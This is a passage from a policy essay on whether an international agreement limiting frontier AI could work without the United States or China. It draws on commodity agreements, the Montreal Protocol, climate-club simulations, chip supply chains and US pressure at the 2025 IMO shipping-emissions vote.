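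Most of the countries with limits stayed, complied and accepted a second round of targets, but Canada left, and Japan and Russia refused second-round targets. None of the three governments could show that much industry had already left because of the treaty. They objected to bearing a burden their main competitors did not share, which is closer to competitive loss than to displacement.

### Tin and sugar

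Commodity agreements are a more direct test because producers report their output in tonnes. Governments used these agreements to support or steady prices by limiting exports and storing surpluses. Two of the agreements did not include an important producer.

| Agreement | Outside producer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | Brazil, mine output | 6,645 tonnes (1979) | 44,000 tonnes (1988) |
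| Sugar | European Community, exports | 2.70 million tonnes (1977) | 3.57 million tonnes (1978) |
| Sugar | European Community, production | 10.4 million tonnes (1976–77) | 15.0 million tonnes (1981–82) |

The International Tin Agreement began in 1956 with members that mined about 90 percent of the world's tin (Rogers 1990, *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*). Its council bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. If that was not enough, it ordered producing members, which never included Brazil, to export less.

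World demand for tin slumped in the recession of the early 1980s, but the council raised its target price and imposed strict export controls to defend it. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990) reports that members cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years. Brazil, which was outside the agreement, raised its exports by more than half in 1984 alone, to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount. The council kept buying tin to hold the price up, and in October 1985 it ran out of money, with liabilities of £897 million and control of enough tin to supply the world for eight months. The price fell by a third, mines closed, and the members let the agreement expire in 1989 (Mallory 1990).

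Much of Brazil's growth would have come without the agreement, so counting all of it as displacement would overstate the rate. The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong* presents it as a clear case of displacement, in which high prices drew in producers who had accepted no limits. But Brazil's mines had the lowest costs in the world, and their output was far higher in 1988, three years after the price collapsed, than before the collapse. Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* adds that sales from Brazil and China later did much to defeat a second attempt by producers to limit supply.

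The council also had other problems. The United States was selling tin from a huge military stockpile. Smuggling was a compliance failure inside member states, unrelated to which states had joined. The council set its target price in Malaysian currency but borrowed in pounds. As the pound fell, the minimum price it had to defend rose from £7,000 a tonne in 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. Bolivia and the United States had declined to join the final agreement in 1982, before the worst of the crisis. Bolivia, with its expensive mines, had wanted higher prices and a generous quota, so Brazilian competition was at most part of its reason for staying out.

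The tin case shows that a low-cost outsider can grow fast enough to destroy an agreement, even one whose members start with nearly all the world's production. It is less useful for estimating how much restricted AI work would move to outside states, because the tin council bought surplus metal at a guaranteed price, which also kept prices high for Brazilian mines outside the agreement. An AI agreement might leave outsiders with more customers, but its members would be very unlikely to spend money keeping outsiders' prices high.

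Sugar is a better case for calculating a rate. The 1977 sugar agreement took effect in January 1978 without the European Community. Hansard (1977) records a British minister's explanation that the text set no terms for the Community's membership and that negotiators had run out of time to discuss the Community's proposal. Brazil later complained about the Community's export subsidies, and a panel examined the figures in *European Communities* (1980), a report under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization.

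The panel found that the main exporting members kept nearly two million tonnes of sugar off the market in 1978. The Community's exports rose by about 0.87 million tonnes that year, and its share of world sugar exports rose from 9.6 to 14.4 percent. If the agreement caused the whole increase, the Community alone replaced about 43 percent of the sugar that those members withheld.

The true figure was probably much lower. Displacement works by making the restricted activity more profitable elsewhere, but world sugar prices stayed low until late 1979. European farmers did not respond to those prices anyway, because the Community guaranteed them a higher price for most of their crop and paid exporters the difference. Production continued to grow after 1978, reaching 15 million tonnes in 1981–82 (Hansard, 1984), mainly because of that farm policy and better harvests. The panel also found no clear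 general evidence that European sugar had directly replaced Brazilian sugar in particular countries. An outsider can thus undo the members' work for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and in this case a looser agreement would not have reduced European exports.

The European Commission's *Negotiations for a New International Sugar Agreement* (1983) said that the agreement had been ineffective largely because the European Community was outside it. The Commission had an incentive to say this, because it was arguing for a seat in the next negotiations. It also listed problems that European membership would not have fixed. Exporters had sold as much as they could in 1976 and 1977 to earn larger quotas, and in 1982 the quotas added up to 16.5 million tonnes while demand was 12.1 million. Stocks were too small, and Cuban sugar reached the market through communist countries that had not joined.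 Over five years, the price stayed within the agreed range for 12 months.

The Commission's paper contains the best evidence in either case for the last step of displacement, the loss of support. Members resented the Community's freedom to do as it liked, and this tempted them to meet only "the strict letter of their obligations". They stayed in and voted to renegotiate a year early, hoping to bring the Community in, but the 1984 agreement that followed had no export quotas.

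World sugar exports rose by a quarter in 1977 as sellers shipped what they could before the quotas applied. AI developers who expected a limit on training could likewise start their largest runs early, so the agreement would at first speed up training.

All of the main postwar commodity agreements eventually collapsed, according to the World Bank, and their members produced about 65 percent of world output on average. Because all of them left substantial production outside, their record cannot show whether complete membership would have prevented their collapse.

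### Where AI work could go

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team describes four ways states outside its proposed halt could gain from it. Researchers could move to those states. Companies in member states could secretly move research abroad. Outsiders could improve their algorithms until the algorithms needed fewer chips. Less careful firms outside could also undercut firms inside, which would then lobby their governments against the agreement. The team argues from general principles and does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

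No agreement yet limits frontier AI development, so nobody has been able to measure how much work one would push to states outside it. The closest evidence comes from how companies and customers responded to other rules.

Small companies can move quickly. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It reportedly took about 40 of its roughly 120 staff in China and dismissed most of the rest. It was responding to American limits on investment and chips, not to safety rules. MIRI's team fears that even a few such moves would help an outside programme disproportionately, because so few people can advance frontier AI. This is plausible if the outside country has little expertise. But the United States already has thousands of these researchers, so gaining a few dozen from London or Paris would matter less to it than losing them would matter to Britain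 or France.

Research can move without anyone emigrating. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained a model there on rented servers with American chips that they could not buy at home. Their company kept its staff and headquarters in China. An agreement that applied only to data centres on members' territory would not cover such training.

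Some of the progress outside would come from better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, an outsider with a hundredth of the computing power behind today's best models could match them in about four and a half years. Catching up would probably take longer, since the estimate reflects the work of researchers everywhere and a halt would stop many of them. MIRI's team likewise thinks a country with few chips would need many years. An outside power that already has the chips would not face this delay.

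Some evidence supports the expectation of MIRI's team that firms will lobby. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Union to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years to protect Europe's competitiveness. In November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, citing missing technical standards among other reasons. The companies were describing losses they expected, so the episode does not show that business had already moved.

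Delayed releases are weak evidence that restrictions push AI development abroad. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and Meta launched its assistant there in March 2025 after a delay over privacy. The companies had developed both products mainly in the United States, so no development left Europe. The rules at issue also concerned competition and personal data, not the dangers of frontier models.

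Bans on using a model are easier to evade. When Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT blocked in the country in spring 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a user's location rose at the same time.

### Whether AI moves more easily than tin or carbon

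In the early 1980s, 114 countries grew sugar, and Brazil could mine tin without anyone's permission. Frontier AI needs sites that use as much electricity as a city and advanced chips that only a handful of manufacturers make. A small country outside the agreement could not expand AI development as Brazil expanded tin mining unless somebody sold it the equipment. Large sites are also hard to hide and impossible to move.

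A limit on data centres in one country might leave existing ones in place but still send most new ones to its neighbours. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and energy, and resumed only slowly in 2022. Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which went from almost no capacity to one of the region's largest data-centre hubs in about five years.

Software moves much faster than tin. A company can copy a finished model to another continent in hours, and a researcher can rent computing power there without leaving home. A large developer may already have offices and data centres in countries both inside and outside the agreement. If Britain restricted a training run at Google DeepMind, Google could run it in the United States with few other changes.

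Displacement therefore depends largely on which countries stay outside. If the United States and China were both members, a shortage of chips in almost every other country would keep the displacement rate low. If the United States stayed out, restricted work could move to the country with the most chips, money and researchers. The rate might then be close to 100 percent, although there would be little work to displace. For example, if strict rules had driven the developers of Europe's three notable models of 2024 to the United States, Europe would have lost those models, but the number worldwide would have stayed the same.

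To prevent this, MIRI's team would have members make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Auditors inside selected organisations would look for work being secretly moved abroad, and the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, so that outsiders would have to offer more to hire them. These payments could work whichever states stay outside. The legal ban would be much weaker if the United States stayed outside, because it would have no reason to hand over a French engineer working legally in California, who would risk arrest only by returning to France.

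## Trade restrictions on outsiders and benefits reserved for members

Members of an agreement without the United States can decide what a Californian company may buy from them and sell to them, even though the agreement cannot stop a French engineer from working there. A *club* is a coalition that reserves benefits for members or imposes costs on outsiders to make joining worthwhile. Economists have studied clubs mainly as a remedy for free-riding on climate policy, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer is the usual example of a successful one. An AI club could offer or withhold chips, computing power and customers, but both outside powers already have a great deal of all three.

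### How a club changes the decision to join

In the ten-state example, a state that joins a coalition of four or more ends up 7 worse off than if it had stayed out, because it loses 10 from its own restraint and gains only 3. A club has to make up that difference with trade restrictions on outsiders or benefits reserved for members.

Suppose each member imposes a penalty p on every outsider, such as a tariff, and gives every other member a benefit b, such as access to its chips. An outsider facing k members gets O(k) − pk if it stays out and M(k + 1) + bk if it joins. Joining pays if

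(p + b) × k ≥ 7.

The pull of each member is p + b. The larger it is, the fewer members the club needs before the next state wants to join. The last column of the table adds retaliation by an outside power, which lowers each member's payoff by 4 and raises the gap from 7 to 11.

| Pull per member | Members needed before the next state joins | The same, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 22 |
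| 0.8 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

Four of the ten states form a coalition without any inducement. If the pull of trade restrictions and member benefits is 2, those four attract a fifth, each new member makes joining more attractive, and every willing state joins. If the pull is 1.2, two more states would have to join at a loss before the coalition could grow by itself. If it is 0.8, the coalition needs nine members to attract a tenth, so it cannot grow at all when one of the ten states refuses on principle.

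Retaliation can stop even the strongest club in the table. If each member loses 4 to retaliation, a coalition needs at least five members to be worthwhile, but a club that relies on penalties alone needs six before it can attract anyone else.

In the example, every member adds equally to outsiders' incentive to join. In reality, a state with a huge market or a factory that nobody can replace adds much more, so a club loses more of that incentive when a leading power stays outside than when a typical state does.

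### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty of 1987 used both penalties and benefits. It could take effect only after ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the restricted chemicals. The United States and the European Community each used roughly 30 percent, so the treaty could hardly take effect without either. Both ratified it, and it came into force on 1 January 1989.

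Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with states outside the treaty. From 1990, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. A later amendment also stopped exports of these chemicals to outsiders from 1993, and in the same year most members stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. An outsider with a CFC factory could therefore no longer sell to members, and one without a factory could no longer buy from them the CFCs it needed to service its existing refrigerators. Members could exempt an outsider that proved it was obeying the treaty's limits.

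The treaty also included plans for a ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible, partly because customs officers could not tell which circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although it let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years. Both governments objected that rich countries had done the damage and that substitutes would be expensive. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

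*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) cites Barrett's review of environmental treaties, which found that the few effective ones all used external penalties, meaning penalties drawn from another relationship such as trade. But the ozone treaty also had two advantages unrelated to its trade measures, so those measures may not explain all of its success.

The Montreal Protocol had the advantage of costing little relative to its expected benefits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The agency put the benefits at $1,373 billion even if no other country cut its CFCs. The largest producer also wanted the treaty. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making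 them. It expected to sell the substitutes, and it preferred a treaty to American rules that its foreign rivals could ignore.

For China and India, the fund probably mattered more than the trade ban. Both had openly asked for money, and both joined after they were promised it, more than a year after the import ban began. The ban gave them less reason to hold out for more money. Its effect is easier to see in South Korea, which had planned to expand its CFC production but depended on exports of refrigerators, cars and electronics, and joined in 1992. Members hardly ever had to enforce the ban, because almost every producer had joined by the time it was complete. This could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary.

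The leading producer of CFCs was in the Montreal Protocol from the start, and the states that needed persuading were future producers. If the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, members would be restricting trade with the country that makes most of the AI they use, and no company has a safe substitute for frontier AI to sell them.

### What climate simulations find

Nordhaus tested a climate club in a model with 15 regions. Members charge at least an agreed price for carbon and impose the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. No region joined when the club had no tariff.

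| Carbon price asked of members, per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joined | Tariff that brings in nearly every region |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | about 2 to 3% |
| $50 | 36% | about 5% |
| $100 | 72% | none up to 10% |

A tariff achieves less as a club asks more of its members, because joining becomes more burdensome while the penalty for staying out remains the same. At most tariff rates, requiring a carbon price of $100 reduces emissions less than requiring $50, since most regions prefer to pay the tariff. For AI, a duty to report accidents resembles the low prices in the table, and a halt in frontier development resembles the highest price or one well beyond it.

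Nordhaus also calculates whether the United States would gain by joining if all other rich countries had already joined, at a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside, but a 4 percent tariff would make it $44.1 billion better off inside.

Most of that difference comes from the tariffs the United States would collect as a member. They would bring it $36.7 billion, whereas the tariffs it would face as an outsider would cost it only $15.6 billion. If joining gave the United States no new tariffs to charge, its gain would fall to $7.4 billion. In 2025 the American government raised tariffs on most of its trading partners without joining any club. A power that already charges such tariffs would gain little from a club's permission, and joining might require it to give up some of its tariffs on members.

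The penalties are also small relative to the US economy. If every other region belonged to the club and charged a 2 percent tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year, or 0.06 percent of its national income at the time. One large technology company can spend more than that on data centres in a year.

The model has two weaknesses for this question. It assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and it underestimates how well agreements without penalties hold. The original Kyoto coalition collapses in every run, but most of the real Kyoto members with emissions limits stayed and complied.

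Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allow outsiders to retaliate with their own tariffs. In their model, a core group starts the club, trades freely with anyone who joins and imposes the tariffs that suit it best on everyone else. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every country joins.

| Who starts the club | Highest carbon price, per tonne | Fall in world emissions |
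|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |
| Ideal policy everywhere, for comparison | $156 | 41.0% |

In the model, even a club that the EU starts alone eventually includes the United States and China, but its requirements have to be much lower. The order in which countries join depends on their trade. When the EU and the United States start the club, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round, China in the fifth and India in the sixth. This suggests that a coalition of middle-sized AI states should begin with modest duties and its closest trading partners. However, the model assumes that every country joins as soon as it would benefit, so it doesn't account for a government that refuses on principle or expects to win a race.

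Other research is less encouraging about starting without the United States. According to Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, when outsiders retaliate, trade sanctions help a coalition grow only if it is already above a certain size. Below that size, the coalition loses more from the retaliation than it gains from the sanctions, and it falls apart. In a later summary of their published study, they conclude that sanctions cannot succeed unless both Europe and the United States take part.

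The two models therefore disagree on whether Europe could do it alone. This may be partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour lower the carbon price until everyone is willing to join, and treat the core members as committed while the others decide. If so, Europe's chances depend on how low a carbon price it asks for and whether the first members can endure a period of retaliation.

*The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of what happens when a major power stays out. It simulates climate clubs among 168 countries, with each member required to spend 1 percent of its national income on cutting emissions. It compares what happens when the United States starts clubs, joins other countries' clubs if it gains by doing so, or refuses to join on any terms. A club can attract countries with better access to members' markets,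 promises to cut emissions further if others join, or money.

| How the club attracts members | Average change in coverage if the US refuses instead of being willing to join | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | −5 percentage points of world emissions | about 60 |
| Market access and conditional promises | −12 percentage points | 41 |
| Payments to new members | None in the cases tested | None |

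Outcomes vary widely around these averages. In many cases the club loses only the American share of emissions, 14 percent, or loses nothing because the United States would not have joined anyway. In a few, the American refusal leads other members to leave too. A club started by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa can grow to include the whole world if market access is valuable enough and the United States is willing to join, but it attracts nobody if the United States refuses. Occasionally a refusal helps, as when China and the EU offer India the promises they would otherwise have made to the United States.

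In the model, losing the United States as a founder damages a climate club more than losing it as a later member. Without the United States, clubs seldom cover more than half of world emissions, and they need another large economy to lead. In an earlier run, a club started by thirty small and vulnerable countries attracted only China, even when the benefits of membership were very generous.

Of the three inducements, payments work best when the United States stays out. The EU could pay $66 billion to build a climate club covering 63 percent of emissions, and an American refusal to join would not change that. Sprinz and colleagues note that payments are politically harder than the other two.

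Covering half of the world's emissions is a respectable result for a climate agreement, because every tonne cut helps, but similar coverage would be a poor result for an AI risk that a single careless developer can cause. The models also measure the incentive to join that ordinary trade creates, whereas an AI club might be able to withhold something more specific.

### Who controls the chips

An advanced AI chip depends on suppliers in several countries. An American company usually designs it with American software. A factory in Taiwan then prints the circuits onto silicon, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which mostly come from South Korea.

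The table shows what a coalition would hold if the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all took part.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Without China | Without the United States | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US), Huawei (China) | Nearly everything | Chinese designs | Very little |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany, with much of the work in the US) | Nearly everything | Little | Little |
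| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US), SMIC (China) | All the most advanced plants | Most of them, except those on American soil | Most of them, except those on American soil |
| Advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Everything | The machines, but not their American light sources | The machines, but not their American light sources |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly everything | Most | Most |

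A coalition that included the United States but not China would control almost the entire AI chip supply chain. Its trade restrictions would resemble current American export controls, which the Netherlands and Japan have partly matched, but they would be tied to a safety agreement. China would still make, smuggle and rent chips, but it would have fewer of them, and they would be worse on average.

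If the United States stays outside, the members still seem to be in a strong position, because American companies cannot train future models without Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. But that position would be hard to use. ASML makes the light sources for its best chipmaking machines in San Diego. The United States also claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology, and in 2020 it used this authority to make TSMC stop supplying Huawei. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also be threatening a country they rely on for their military defence.

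Taiwan raises a further problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it could not join a UN treaty. It could follow the rules from outside, as it has done with the Montreal Protocol, but a coalition that included China would find even that awkward to arrange.

An embargo would also leave existing chips where they are. Since the United States already has most of the world's known AI computing power, a ban on new chips would slow the growth of American computing power for some years before it gave any other country a lead.

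A threat by members to cut off the chip supply would also have little credibility because an embargo would hurt them so much. A tariff can benefit the country that charges it, which is why Nordhaus prefers small tariffs to sanctions that hurt the country imposing them. A chip embargo on the United States would be an extreme example of such a sanction. TSMC, Taiwan's leading company, got about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers in 2025, so the American government would have good reason to doubt that Taiwan would give up most of the company's income to enforce an AI treaty.

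### A club led by both powers

The proposal by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), avoids these problems by putting both powers in charge. Members would not train any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly fewer than many recent models close to the frontier needed. They would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities that inspectors monitor.

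Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that stay out would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. If that failed, members could turn to economic sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, more forceful measures to disrupt dangerous projects.

The offer of infrastructure is attractive because nobody outside the agreement could match it. With the United States and China both inside, a country that wanted advanced chips could not buy them elsewhere. In the climate models too, a benefit attracts members only if outsiders cannot get it some other way. If either power stayed out, it could sell chips or computing time to countries that did not want inspectors, and membership would lose much of its appeal.

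Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China. This is plausible, but it is little help in working out how to get those two to join. They acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose building up to one in stages. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

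### A club led by neither

The middle-power plan has a 20 percent entry threshold, so it could start without either leading AI power, and it is designed to pressure both into joining. Its members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to all outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties would then rise with the danger of an outsider's activities, from tighter export bans to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The plan also raises the possibility of action beyond sanctions in the most extreme cases.

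The members would agree in advance on which research triggers which penalty, so an outside power would know where the limits were. They would also impose penalties all at once, so it could not single out the first country to act. The hope is that each new member would make staying out more damaging, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. At that point both might prefer cooperation to the race.

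The first part of this hope fits the simulations, in which clubs often grow faster once they are large. The second part is doubtful, because China might welcome a coalition that denied chips to the United States, but it would have to accept limits and inspections on its own developers in return. The United States would face the same choice about a coalition that denied chips to China.

Timing is an even bigger problem. By the plan's own account, a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence might tolerate complete isolation for a chance of total victory, so economic pressure has to work before a superpower reaches that belief. But few governments will isolate their largest trading partner without clear evidence of danger, and by the time they have it, trade penalties may be too weak.

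The plan would work better as a way to hold middle powers together. Export bans that apply only to outsiders give a country such as India a reason to join whatever its view of superintelligence, if the members make something India needs and cannot buy from the United States.

### Import rules for certified countries

A milder version of the same idea judges countries by their rules instead of punishing them for their membership status. In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets international standards. It would inspect governments and leave them to supervise their own companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities rather than individual airlines. The scheme would not cover military AI.

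Certification would matter because states would write it into their trade law. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

Certification could suit a reluctant power better than a treaty. The Senate might never ratify an AI agreement, but American companies that wanted to keep their foreign customers could press Congress to pass rules good enough for certification. The Montreal Protocol similarly allowed trade with outsiders that obeyed its limits.

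The import ban resembles the part of the Montreal Protocol that its members gave up. Inspectors cannot tell from a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. If the United States were uncertified, a strict reading of the rule would cover a large share of the world's manufactured goods, including many that members make with American software. A workable rule would have to cover only AI services and products that plainly contain a model, which are easier to identify.

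That narrower rule would put less pressure on outsiders. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour similarly found that border taxes based on the carbon content of imports achieved only 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon pricing could add, largely because most emissions come from things that never cross a border. Most American use of AI is also domestic, and import rules abroad would not reach it or the laboratories' internal research. They would still protect people in member countries from uncertified products, whatever the outside power did.

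### Retaliation and replacement

The main objection to all these measures is that a leading power can retaliate or replace what the club withholds. Retaliation can start within days and threatens the members' unity, while developing replacements takes years but permanently removes the club's leverage.

Supporters of clubs have several answers to retaliation. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to permit the penalty tariffs and forbid any response to them. That would require the outside power to respect the amended law, and the United States has disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges. The middle-power plan has members act together so that retaliation is spread across all of them. But real disputes suggest that a government that wanted to break up the club would concentrate on the member most dependent on its market or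 its army. Compensating whichever member was attacked would be a better defence than simultaneous action alone, though it would need money set aside in advance.

A third answer is that trade measures can work even when the target can retaliate. In *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Hagen mentions a model by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues that reached this conclusion, but points out that they did not test whether members would want to stay. For an AI club without the United States, members leaving is the greater worry.

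Countries have already begun to replace foreign chip supplies with their own, even without an AI club restricting trade. China has spent heavily on its chip industry, especially since the American export controls of October 2022. Within a year of those controls, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. The United States set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise domestic chip factories, and TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona.

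Even restrictions short of a ban can lead the target country to find other sources. When Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies kept their factories running and began to make more hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, or buy more of it from outside Japan.

Some parts of the chip supply chain, however, are much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. ASML and its suppliers needed decades to perfect their machines. A club whose leverage lasts ten years could still achieve a lot if the dangerous period comes within that time. But an embargo can have its full effect only once, and even the threat of one is enough to start the search for alternatives. If members talked about an embargo for years before they were ready to impose it, outsiders would have time to develop alternatives while they could still buy what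 they needed.

Rewards for members avoid much of this trouble, because an outside power has less reason to retaliate against a benefit it has declined. Members could share computing power or pay for developing countries to train inspectors and buy hardware, as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerator factories. The simulations also suggest that money loses less of its effect than other inducements when the United States stays out. Money would not persuade the United States to join, though, and the United States could offer many of the same countries better models and more chips.

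Members should not reserve their safety research or warnings about dangerous faults for one another, even though outsiders would value both. Withholding a fix from an American developer would give that developer a small reason to want its government to join, but leave everyone exposed to the unfixed model in the meantime.

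## When an outside power's pressure or example draws members away

An outside power can use trade measures against members, just as members have used them against outsiders. It can apply *pressure* by threatening or rewarding members one at a time until each prefers to leave or to vote for a weaker agreement. It can also draw members away by *example*, when other governments see that it hasn't joined and conclude that joining is pointless or unfair.

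Pressure and example are hard to tell apart in a list of signatures, because in both cases other countries follow the power in staying out. But they call for different responses. A government under threat needs protection or compensation, which would not help with one that has stopped believing in the agreement.

### Why threats work on one member at a time

Suppose the treaty in the ten-state example binds nobody until seven states have joined. Exactly seven join, and each ends up 11 better off. One of the three outsiders is a power that wants to destroy the treaty, and it can inflict losses of 14 in total before the dispute hurts it too much.

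| How the power uses its 14 | What a threatened member gets by staying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over all seven members | 11 − 2 = 9 | All seven stay |
| Concentrated on one member | 11 − 14 = −3 | That member leaves and the treaty lapses |

The treaty is worth 77 in total to its members, but threatening one member with a loss of 14 is enough to end it. The other six then lose 66 between them. They could have compensated the target in full for about 2.3 each, but they would have had to agree on this in advance, and each would rather let the others pay.

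If the outside power does not say whom it will punish, each member has to guess what the others will do. A government that expects another to give in has no reason to hold out, since it would risk punishment for a treaty that is about to lapse. All seven members may therefore give in, even though they would do better by standing firm together. If the threat works, the power never has to carry it out and can use it again on the next state.

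### The vote on shipping emissions

In 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, came close to adopting the first worldwide price on an industry's greenhouse gas emissions. Under its net-zero framework, ships that missed their emissions targets would pay $100 or $380 per tonne, depending on how far they fell short. The money would go into a fund for cleaner ships and developing countries. Governments approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. They planned to adopt it formally in October.

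The United States walked out of the April talks and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025), issued by four cabinet secretaries in August, put other governments "on notice" that the United States would not hesitate to retaliate. A week before the October vote, the United States threatened visa restrictions, commercial penalties, sanctions on officials and a ban on ships from countries that voted in favour, according to AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025).

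A European official quoted in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) said the Americans had summoned negotiators to the US embassy in London and threatened their family members' visas.

On 17 October the meeting voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi proposal to postpone the decision for a year. The vote would have tied if four countries had switched from supporting the delay to opposing it. China, India, Kenya, Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas were among the countries that had backed the framework in April but backed the delay in October (Climate Home News, 2025). Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, abstained, while most of the European Union voted against postponement.

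A Finnish delegate told Dialogue Earth that the Americans had concentrated on small island states and "big flag states". Flag states earn fees by registering ships, many of which belong to foreign companies. If American ports turned away ships registered in Panama, the owners could register them somewhere else, and Panama might not get the business back. Flag states also have unusual influence at the IMO, because an amendment cannot take effect if countries with half of the world's shipping tonnage object. This fits the seven-member example, because the United States put the most pressure on states that had a lot to lose and whose support mattered most.

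Pressure does not explain every switch. Saint Kitts and Nevis switched, but so did China and India, which are much harder to intimidate. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they wanted to know how the fund would distribute its money, and Dominica's also feared higher import prices. The October question was also different, since a government could like the framework and still want another year. But the main design had not changed since April, while the threats had become much more specific, so pressure probably explains a good part of the switching.

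The extra year did not rescue the framework, but most states that spoke at a working group in late November still supported its original design, according to a University College London summary cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). The US State Department's spokesperson exaggerated in May 2026 when claiming a "total collapse in support" for the framework and crediting a coalition with Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina (Pigott (2026), in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*).

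Even so, the session that ended on 4 December did not vote on it. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports the explanation of the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, that members wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could complicate later work. The United States had also continued its threats. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US shipping regulator had threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that supported the measures.

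Members approved an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline drops the two separate emissions targets, at least at first. It would also let companies invest in green shipping projects, some of which could earn them a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Talks resume in April 2027, and the rules could not take effect before 2029, two years later than planned.

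As a voting member of the IMO, the United States has therefore won a long delay and a weaker starting point, although most governments still favour the original design. States that negotiated an AI agreement among themselves would not have to give the United States a vote, but it could still threaten them.

### The exemption from the global minimum tax

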